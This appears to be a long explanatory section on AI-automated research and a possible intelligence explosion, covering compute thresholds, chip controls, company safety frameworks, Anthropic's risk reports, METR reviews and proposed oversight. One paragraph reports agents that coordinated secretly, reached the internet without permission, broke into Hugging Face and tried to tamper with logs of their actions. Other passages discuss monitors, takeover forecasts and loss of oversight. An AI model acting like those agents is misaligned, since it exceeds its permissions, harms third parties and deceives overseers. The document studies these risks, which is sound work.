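Greenblatt and Mallen don't expect this warning to come. Greenblatt estimates that if AI that outperforms the best human experts arrives before 2040, there is about a 75 per cent chance that a company could reach takeover-capable AI without the extra chips, and about a 60 per cent chance that it would actually happen that way. He says he would probably change these numbers on reflection. They are higher than his estimate for a software-only singularity because a company could also get there through a one-time speed-up, a single large algorithmic advance or the purchase of chips that existing plants can make. When he and Mallen wrote, AI chips made up only about 15 per cent of the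 most advanced production at TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer. Switching the rest to AI would have increased the supply more than sixfold without any new plants. The capacity left to switch has probably shrunk since, but visible construction of new plants might still begin later than one would hope.

Paul Christiano, whose forecast leaves one of the shortest warning times in the current debate, expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in TheZvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz himself considers a loss of control in 2027 realistic but unlikely, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report. Because so much of that report is redacted, outsiders can't check whether it supports a forecast as specific as Christiano's.

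### Compute thresholds when software improves quickly

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as a rough measure of danger. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and then classes the model as posing a systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, text in force on 27 July 2026). The provider has to assess the model's risks, test it for dangerous abilities, secure it against attack and report serious incidents. The threshold for counting as general-purpose is lower, at 10^23 FLOP (*Neu*, a German trade article from Digital Magazin). Providers of models between the two thresholds have lighter duties, such as documentation and compliance with copyright law.

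Comparing two models shows the weakness of this approach. Austria's regulator estimates that Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, well over the upper threshold. Judging by its much smaller number of chip-hours, DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well under that threshold, yet it did at least as well as Meta's model on DeepSeek's own tests.

The faster software improves, the sooner this happens to every level of ability. The table shows how long it would be before developers could use less compute to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The rates of 10 and 50 times come from Anson Ho at Epoch AI, who gives them as his best guess and upper limit.

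| Annual gain in efficiency | Until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Until 10^23 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50 times | 7 months | 14 months |
| 10 times, with progress sped up tenfold | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |

These times are too short if much of the gain appears only in large training runs, because a developer working at 10^23 FLOP would not get the full benefit. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a fixed threshold stops corresponding to a particular level of danger within a few years.

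The Act allows for some of this. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect developments such as better algorithms, and the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, regardless of the compute it used. Conversely, a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can try to show that it is not dangerous enough to qualify as a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines also continue to treat a smaller, more efficient version of a general-purpose model as general-purpose. This covers compressed copies of large models, but not an efficient model trained from scratch.

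By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to revising the upper threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. The Commission would have to raise the threshold as training runs grow to single out the few leading developers, but lower it as software improves to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, so no single threshold can do both.

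In a software-only singularity, a leading developer would stay above the compute threshold, so its duties would not lapse. But training compute would hardly change, so the measure would not show that each new model was much more capable than the last. The Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines since 2 August 2026. A campaigner quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. In the faster runs of Forethought's simulation, software alone produces several years of AI progress in about three to six months.

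### What chip controls could still do

Fast software progress also weakens export controls as a way to keep a particular ability from a rival, because the controls limit the rival's supply of chips. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and the rival gets the same methods, it can match today's best models in about a year with a tenth of the chips.

They do more to preserve a lead, because automated researchers need chips to run on. Suppose two developers start with equally good software, one has ten times as many chips, and neither can copy the other. In the equation for fully automated research, with λ at 1 and r at 1.5, the larger developer could improve its software 32-fold in about 100 days, while the smaller one would need about 1,000. If λ were 0.5, the larger developer would be only about three times as fast.

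The lead depends heavily on secrecy. If the smaller developer stole the other's code and methods, it would catch up on software at once, though it could run only a tenth as many researchers. By Chan and colleagues' estimate, that would still be between 200,000 and 20 million.

Limiting the chips that a company uses for automated research would also slow a software-only acceleration, but better software would gradually offset the limit. Suppose a company's software efficiency doubles every 30 days and a regulator halves its chips. Its automated workforce would also halve. With λ at 1, the next doubling would take 60 days and return the workforce to its old size. A one-time cut would therefore delay the company by weeks or months, and the regulator would have to keep cutting to hold it to a fixed pace.

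### Small groups and large owners of chips

Efficiency gains that work at any scale make powerful AI cheaper for everyone. Ho warns that if others can easily copy these gains, novices could soon train dangerous models themselves. On this view, novices would have enough compute to train such models shortly after leading models became good enough to help them build biological weapons.

How soon a small group could match a leading model depends on whether efficiency gains carry over to small training runs. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a group with a thousandth of the compute used for a leading model could match that model in three years. At threefold a year, it would need a little over six. James Tillman calculated a much slower rate for small runs, a doubling about every 13 months. At that rate the group would need about 11 years, and the largest developers would be much further ahead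 by then. Gains that depend on scale therefore favour companies that own a lot of chips, because a small developer would get little from a method even after reading about it.

But a small group doesn't have to train its own model. If a large developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download them and benefit from the developer's scale. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that open models lag the best closed ones by four months. For misuse, this lag probably matters more than the cost of training. A person who wants help designing a virus may need to run only a few copies of a capable model, which takes far fewer chips than running millions of AI researchers.

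If the leading companies progressed ten times faster and open models stayed four months behind, the gap would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. Faster copying could shorten the lag, but it might lengthen if companies stopped releasing models for others to learn from during the acceleration. Estimates of the lag also cover only models that outsiders can test, so they leave out any that companies keep for themselves.

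The same software progress could concentrate power in the short run and spread dangerous abilities later. A company might hold a large lead for months, until its methods leaked or somebody published a comparable model. Governments would then have to deal with very few organizations controlling the most capable systems while older but still dangerous ones spread widely.

### Three risks and the reasons to doubt them

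Chan and colleagues think an explosion would make advanced AI more dangerous in three ways.

**Threats could outpace defences.** An explosion would bring forward risks such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and sudden job losses, and leave less time to prepare. AI can speed up both cyberattacks and the defences against them, but slow decisions inside organisations may still delay defenders. In biology, AI could design vaccines as quickly as viruses, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must make, distribute and administer a vaccine. A model that can help make a pathogen might also arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

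People could also lose oversight of AI development. As AI systems took over research, human researchers would have fewer chances to notice problems and might lose the expertise to fix them. An AI system with harmful aims could then pass those aims on to its successors. Nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to supervise other AI. Supervision can fail even at the present pace, as it did in July 2026. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

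The third danger is that an explosion could remove checks on power. Courts, rival companies and other countries can restrain a powerful actor only if it can't vastly out-think them. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might attack first. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the stronger claim that superintelligence would probably give its owner a decisive military advantage. Inside a country, a small group with secret access to the best AI could use it to manipulate key officials. If AI also ran much of the government, anyone seizing power would need fewer people to cooperate.

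Chan and colleagues also give reasons why none of this may happen. AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it does so at everything else. New technologies would still need slow experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval. AI could also speed up safety research, its spread could prevent any one actor from dominating, and some advances might help defenders more than attackers.

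These doubts don't all reduce the same danger, and some reduce one danger while increasing another. Slow experiments and supply chains would delay a new weapon that needs factories, but they would also delay vaccines. Wide access to AI makes it harder for one government to dominate but easier for a terrorist to get a dangerous model. The gap between narrow and general ability is more reassuring about a total takeover than about cyberattacks, because hacking is one of the fields where AI may become superhuman first.

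### Noah Smith's objection

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks people argue too much about whether an explosion will happen. In a November 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, he points out that nobody counts AI's leap in mathematics over about three years as an explosion. If AI keeps improving at the same steady pace, he expects it to be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. Smith made a similar point earlier, when introducing Naam's September essay, writing that the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" with or without an explosion.

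He adds that steady improvement in a technology can have sudden effects. Studies of electrification and computerised machinery suggest that firms adopt a new technology once it becomes useful enough, and that their productivity then rises quickly for a short time. AI could likewise transform one industry after another without improving faster than it does now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, partly support him. They expect very rapid technological development, for example a century's worth in a decade, once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers. They expect this even with no software feedback loop, no further growth in compute and slower algorithmic progress. But their argument also shows that the speed of technological progress is easy to confuse with the speed of AI progress. Technology could advance dangerously fast while AI itself improved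 steadily, and many of the problems Chan and colleagues describe would still follow.

Smith's own fear is that AI will design viruses that kill most people, as he explained in his introduction to Fist and Khan's essay. That would require a capable model and someone willing to use it, or an AI system that acts by itself. It wouldn't require progress to accelerate, though other threats depend more on how fast AI improves.

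| Threat | Could it arise at today's pace? | What acceleration adds |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered viruses | Yes | Less time to prepare vaccines, protective equipment and safeguards |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | A larger advantage for whoever gets the new model first |
| AI systems escaping control | Yes | Less time to find faults before a more capable system arrives |
| Job losses | Yes | Less time for workers and governments to adjust |
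| One actor gaining decisive power | Less likely, because rivals stay close | A lead of months becomes equivalent to years |

Smith is right about most rows. His objection is weakest for the concentration of power, which depends on one actor's lead over the others. If every leading developer improves at a similar steady rate, a four-month lead is useful but hardly overwhelming. During a software-only singularity, the same lead could amount to years of progress. Even here, fast acceleration isn't strictly necessary, since a company could build a lead slowly if its rivals fell behind or a government shut them down.

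Smith also argues that slowing AI down would achieve little if an explosion is possible. Halving the pace might postpone it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030, and he doubts that anyone could stop AI progress altogether. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* quotes Dario Amodei, who wants a slowdown so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Smith replies that this could work if progress is steady, but that in an explosion safety research would fall behind at once, and superintelligent AI would end up choosing its own values.

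When a defence takes a fixed time to build, a delay of a few years in AI progress would matter more than Smith allows. Suppose a country needs four years to set up vaccine factories, and AI will be able to design a catastrophic virus three years from now. If AI progressed at half that pace, it would gain this ability in six years, two years after the factories were ready. The delay would help in this way whether or not an intelligence explosion came later.

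The value of the extra years for safety research depends on how much of the work can be done before an intelligence explosion starts. If the AI systems that start it are trustworthy and good at checking their successors, safety work done in those years could affect every later generation. If each generation raises new problems that nobody could have studied earlier, Smith's pessimism is better founded. In that case, a slowdown would help only if it also applied after AI had taken over the research, when a company would have the most to gain by going faster.

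## How developers, evaluators and governments watch for it

A rule that applies once AI has taken over research works only if someone can tell when that has happened. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which set out what each company plans to do when its models reach a dangerous level of ability, all include thresholds for AI-driven research. Some thresholds depend on how much of the research AI can do, and others on how fast progress is.

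### What each company counts

| Company and threshold | Work AI can do | Speed of progress | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Two years of normal progress in one, with AI responsible for a substantial part | Closer monitoring, stronger security, alignment tests |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | Help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | None | Stronger security |
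| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | Outperform human research scientists | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example double | Stronger protection against theft of the model |

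Companies revise these documents often, and the OpenAI and Google DeepMind wording is from early 2025.

The two measures can give different results. If experiments are the scarce input, AI could replace every researcher and progress might hardly speed up. Progress can also speed up before AI replaces researchers. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled while AI was still mainly assisting people. Developers also set different thresholds for the speed-up. One that tripled its pace because of AI would meet Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds, but not OpenAI's, which is a fivefold increase.

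Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's speed test is the most detailed. It compares the current pace with the progress Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or compute, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to speed up progress even more if it continues, which is close to a test of whether a feedback loop has begun.

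At the threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed one of the planned steps in October 2026, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Its goal was for the system to match all the outsiders it pays to look for them.

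None of this requires Anthropic to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, recounts that the company's old policy included a commitment to pause. In the current policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but says it can't commit to alone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the current policy as a plan that the company can change at any time. OpenAI's written promise to halt is firmer, though its threshold is much higher.

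### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research to be very low. METR reviewed that judgement in May and found that the evidence didn't adequately support it. METR criticised flaws in Anthropic's staff survey and objected that the company had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

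METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model covered, couldn't do research by itself in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. The lack of public reports is reassuring only if the public can use the model. In its next risk report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

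Anthropic published that second report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, and rated the risk from automated research as low. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models had by then reached the top of its best task-based tests, so those tests could no longer measure further improvement. Anthropic also said its leading indicators pointed to progress accelerating by less than twofold. It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up that began in 2025, but thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining it.

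METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is supposed to give warning before the models become dangerous. According to Zinner, METR used figures from the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times. Even so, most of the researchers working on the question at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

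Anthropic's account then changed within about two weeks, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In its 26 October filing, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because the first was about only one model.

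Zinner, whose article credits a bot as co-author, found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's website. Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and that further reports would follow.

### A baseline, a cause and access

An acceleration of 1.97 times is practically the same as a doubling, given how imprecise measurements of progress are. Small changes to the baseline could move the figure above or below two. METR worries that Anthropic's growth before the acceleration was unusually slow, and the comparison with the company's fastest sustained progress partly addresses that concern.

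The other baseline, progress without AI, becomes harder to estimate as AI spreads. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, more than 90 per cent of the company's AI research now involves AI at least as a collaborator, which leaves little research without AI for comparison. A comparison with the past would understate AI's contribution if ideas are getting harder to find, because progress without AI would have slowed down, and would overstate it if the company has also gained from new staff or an unrelated discovery. Anthropic's policy deals with this by requiring only that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the progress. That is a sensible standard for an early warning, but it leaves a lot to the company's judgement.

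A threshold based on test scores alone would also react late, because a model's scores reflect research that people and AI systems did months earlier. Anthropic can therefore also act on a doubling it expects, as it did in November. But outsiders can't check this kind of decision without seeing the forecasts behind it. Anthropic removed material from METR's assessment, including forecasts for future models, and doesn't state in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

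Access to internal data helps evaluators but leaves some questions open. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR's assessment also took 11 weeks. In that time, Anthropic would have made about five months' worth of progress at twice the old pace, or about two years' worth at ten times the old pace. In the second case, the findings would have been badly out of date when METR published them.

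### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, comes closest to covering research inside companies. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally, and to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any assessments of those internal risks. New York's RAISE Act of December 2025 has similar rules for safety plans and incident reports. In Europe, companies can sign a code of practice that sets out how to comply with the AI Act, but the Act mainly governs models that companies put on the market, and how far it covers purely internal models is debatable.

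A company could obey SB 53 without telling the state what share of its research is done by AI or how quickly its models are improving. This is an example of the gap Chan and colleagues find in the existing rules.

Companies can also give the authorities a weaker document than the one they use themselves. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53. The campaigner Nathan Calvin, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that it contains no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz concludes that a determined company could write a legally adequate risk report that reveals very little.

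Some companies voluntarily publish more. Business Today reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checked each action before an agent carried it out. The system blocked roughly 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to people. Anthropic also estimated that about 6 per cent of its AI research compute went to safety work during one week in July.

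These numbers measure how much work people have handed to the monitoring systems, not how much bad behaviour the systems miss. A low rate of blocked actions could mean the agents behave well or that the monitor is lenient. Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar figures, but acknowledges that there is no common method and that using AI to rate AI's work has its own risks.

### Indicators and inspectors

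Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring regular, standardised reports on three questions.

| Question | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| Could an explosion happen? | How they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and how far compute, data, slow processes and hard-to-automate tasks hold them back |
| Has one started? | The share of research contributions that AI produces, and the pace of gains in algorithmic efficiency |
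| Do people still have control? | How the company decides to give AI more research work, where AI influences high-stakes decisions, who oversees it, and any incidents |

The reports would go to governments and third-party auditors, so companies wouldn't have to publish them. Data on how companies divide their spending would improve estimates of r, the returns to software research. The second row of the table covers both how much research is automated and how fast it progresses, so a regulator could tell whether AI was taking over research without making it much faster.

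Chan and colleagues also suggest more direct supervision. Independent evaluators could test a model before a company uses it internally, or work permanently inside the company, as American nuclear inspectors do at power stations. Governments could limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period, or develop ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare these measures in advance because normal policymaking would be too slow during an intelligence explosion.

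Eth and Davidson's 2025 paper for Forethought is aimed more at developers. They suggest that companies track how much AI is speeding up their software progress, test a model's ability to automate research before using it internally, and set a maximum rate of acceleration that they won't exceed without adequate safeguards. Their limit on software progress would suit a software-only singularity better than a limit on total progress, which can also rise when a company buys more chips. But it would be harder to enforce, because someone would have to separate the gains due to software from those due to chips.

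Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, now supports several of these ideas. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for legislation. According to Mathur's summary in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, they include mandatory risk assessments, independent tests and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, limits on self-improvement and control over the pace of development. Regulators could block the training or internal use of a model if they considered the risk unacceptable.

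### A waiting period between generations

Amodei's most specific proposal is to make companies wait before they use a new model to improve the next one. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic will start with 14 days as an experiment and may lengthen the wait later. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

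A waiting period sets a minimum length for each round of improvement, which by Ord's proof rules out a literal singularity. If each generation had to wait for help from the previous one, a 14-day delay would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a delay of 60 to 90 days would allow about four to six. Judging by the dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 were probably one to two months apart. At that rate, the 14-day wait would delay research only slightly, but the longer one could hold back the next model considerably. The rule would limit the number of rounds but not the size of each gain, because researchers could still use older models during the wait and one generation might improve much more than another.

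In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days far too short to make the process safe. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it keeps to the rule. Research on safety and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Even a company acting in good faith may find the distinction difficult, because a better method for finding a model's mistakes can also help train a more capable model.

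Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that a slowdown in one country can't last long enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He also thinks the United States should pause research and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. An agreement would need reliable tools to detect automated research in other countries, which is one reason Chan and colleagues want governments to develop them early.

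### What monitoring could cost

Supervision has drawbacks even when it works. Delays would postpone medical treatments and other benefits, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse its powers by slowing every company except one that it favours. Strict rules could also take effect after a false alarm. If Anthropic's acceleration turned out to be a single jump, a law that stopped research at a measured doubling would have imposed a long delay for little gain in safety. Reporting requirements are easier to defend in this respect because they are much less disruptive if the alarm is false.

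One reason Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave for the redactions in METR's assessment is that publishing the reports could speed up AI progress. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he says this would worsen the risks METR is worried about. The argument has some force, especially for methods that need no additional chips, because software methods are easy to copy. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason for secrecy, and outsiders who can't see the redacted passages can't tell which reason explains a given redaction.

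The argument is much weaker for overall figures. A rival learns little about how to train a model from the share of research that AI leads, the number of staff or the pace of improvement. Governments could require companies to publish those figures while letting them keep their methods confidential. But working out whether AI caused an acceleration, or whether experiments will soon limit it, may require details that would help a competitor. Chan and colleagues' auditors could examine these details under confidentiality rules, though the public would then have to trust their conclusions.

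Employee-like access may also be hard to obtain. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks companies are already offering evaluators less than this, largely to protect their intellectual property. In his earlier post on METR's findings, he supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A subpoena could overcome a refusal, but it would come after the research had happened. An evaluator already inside the company could see the evidence as it came in, but could tell a regulator about it only if the company or the law allowed it.
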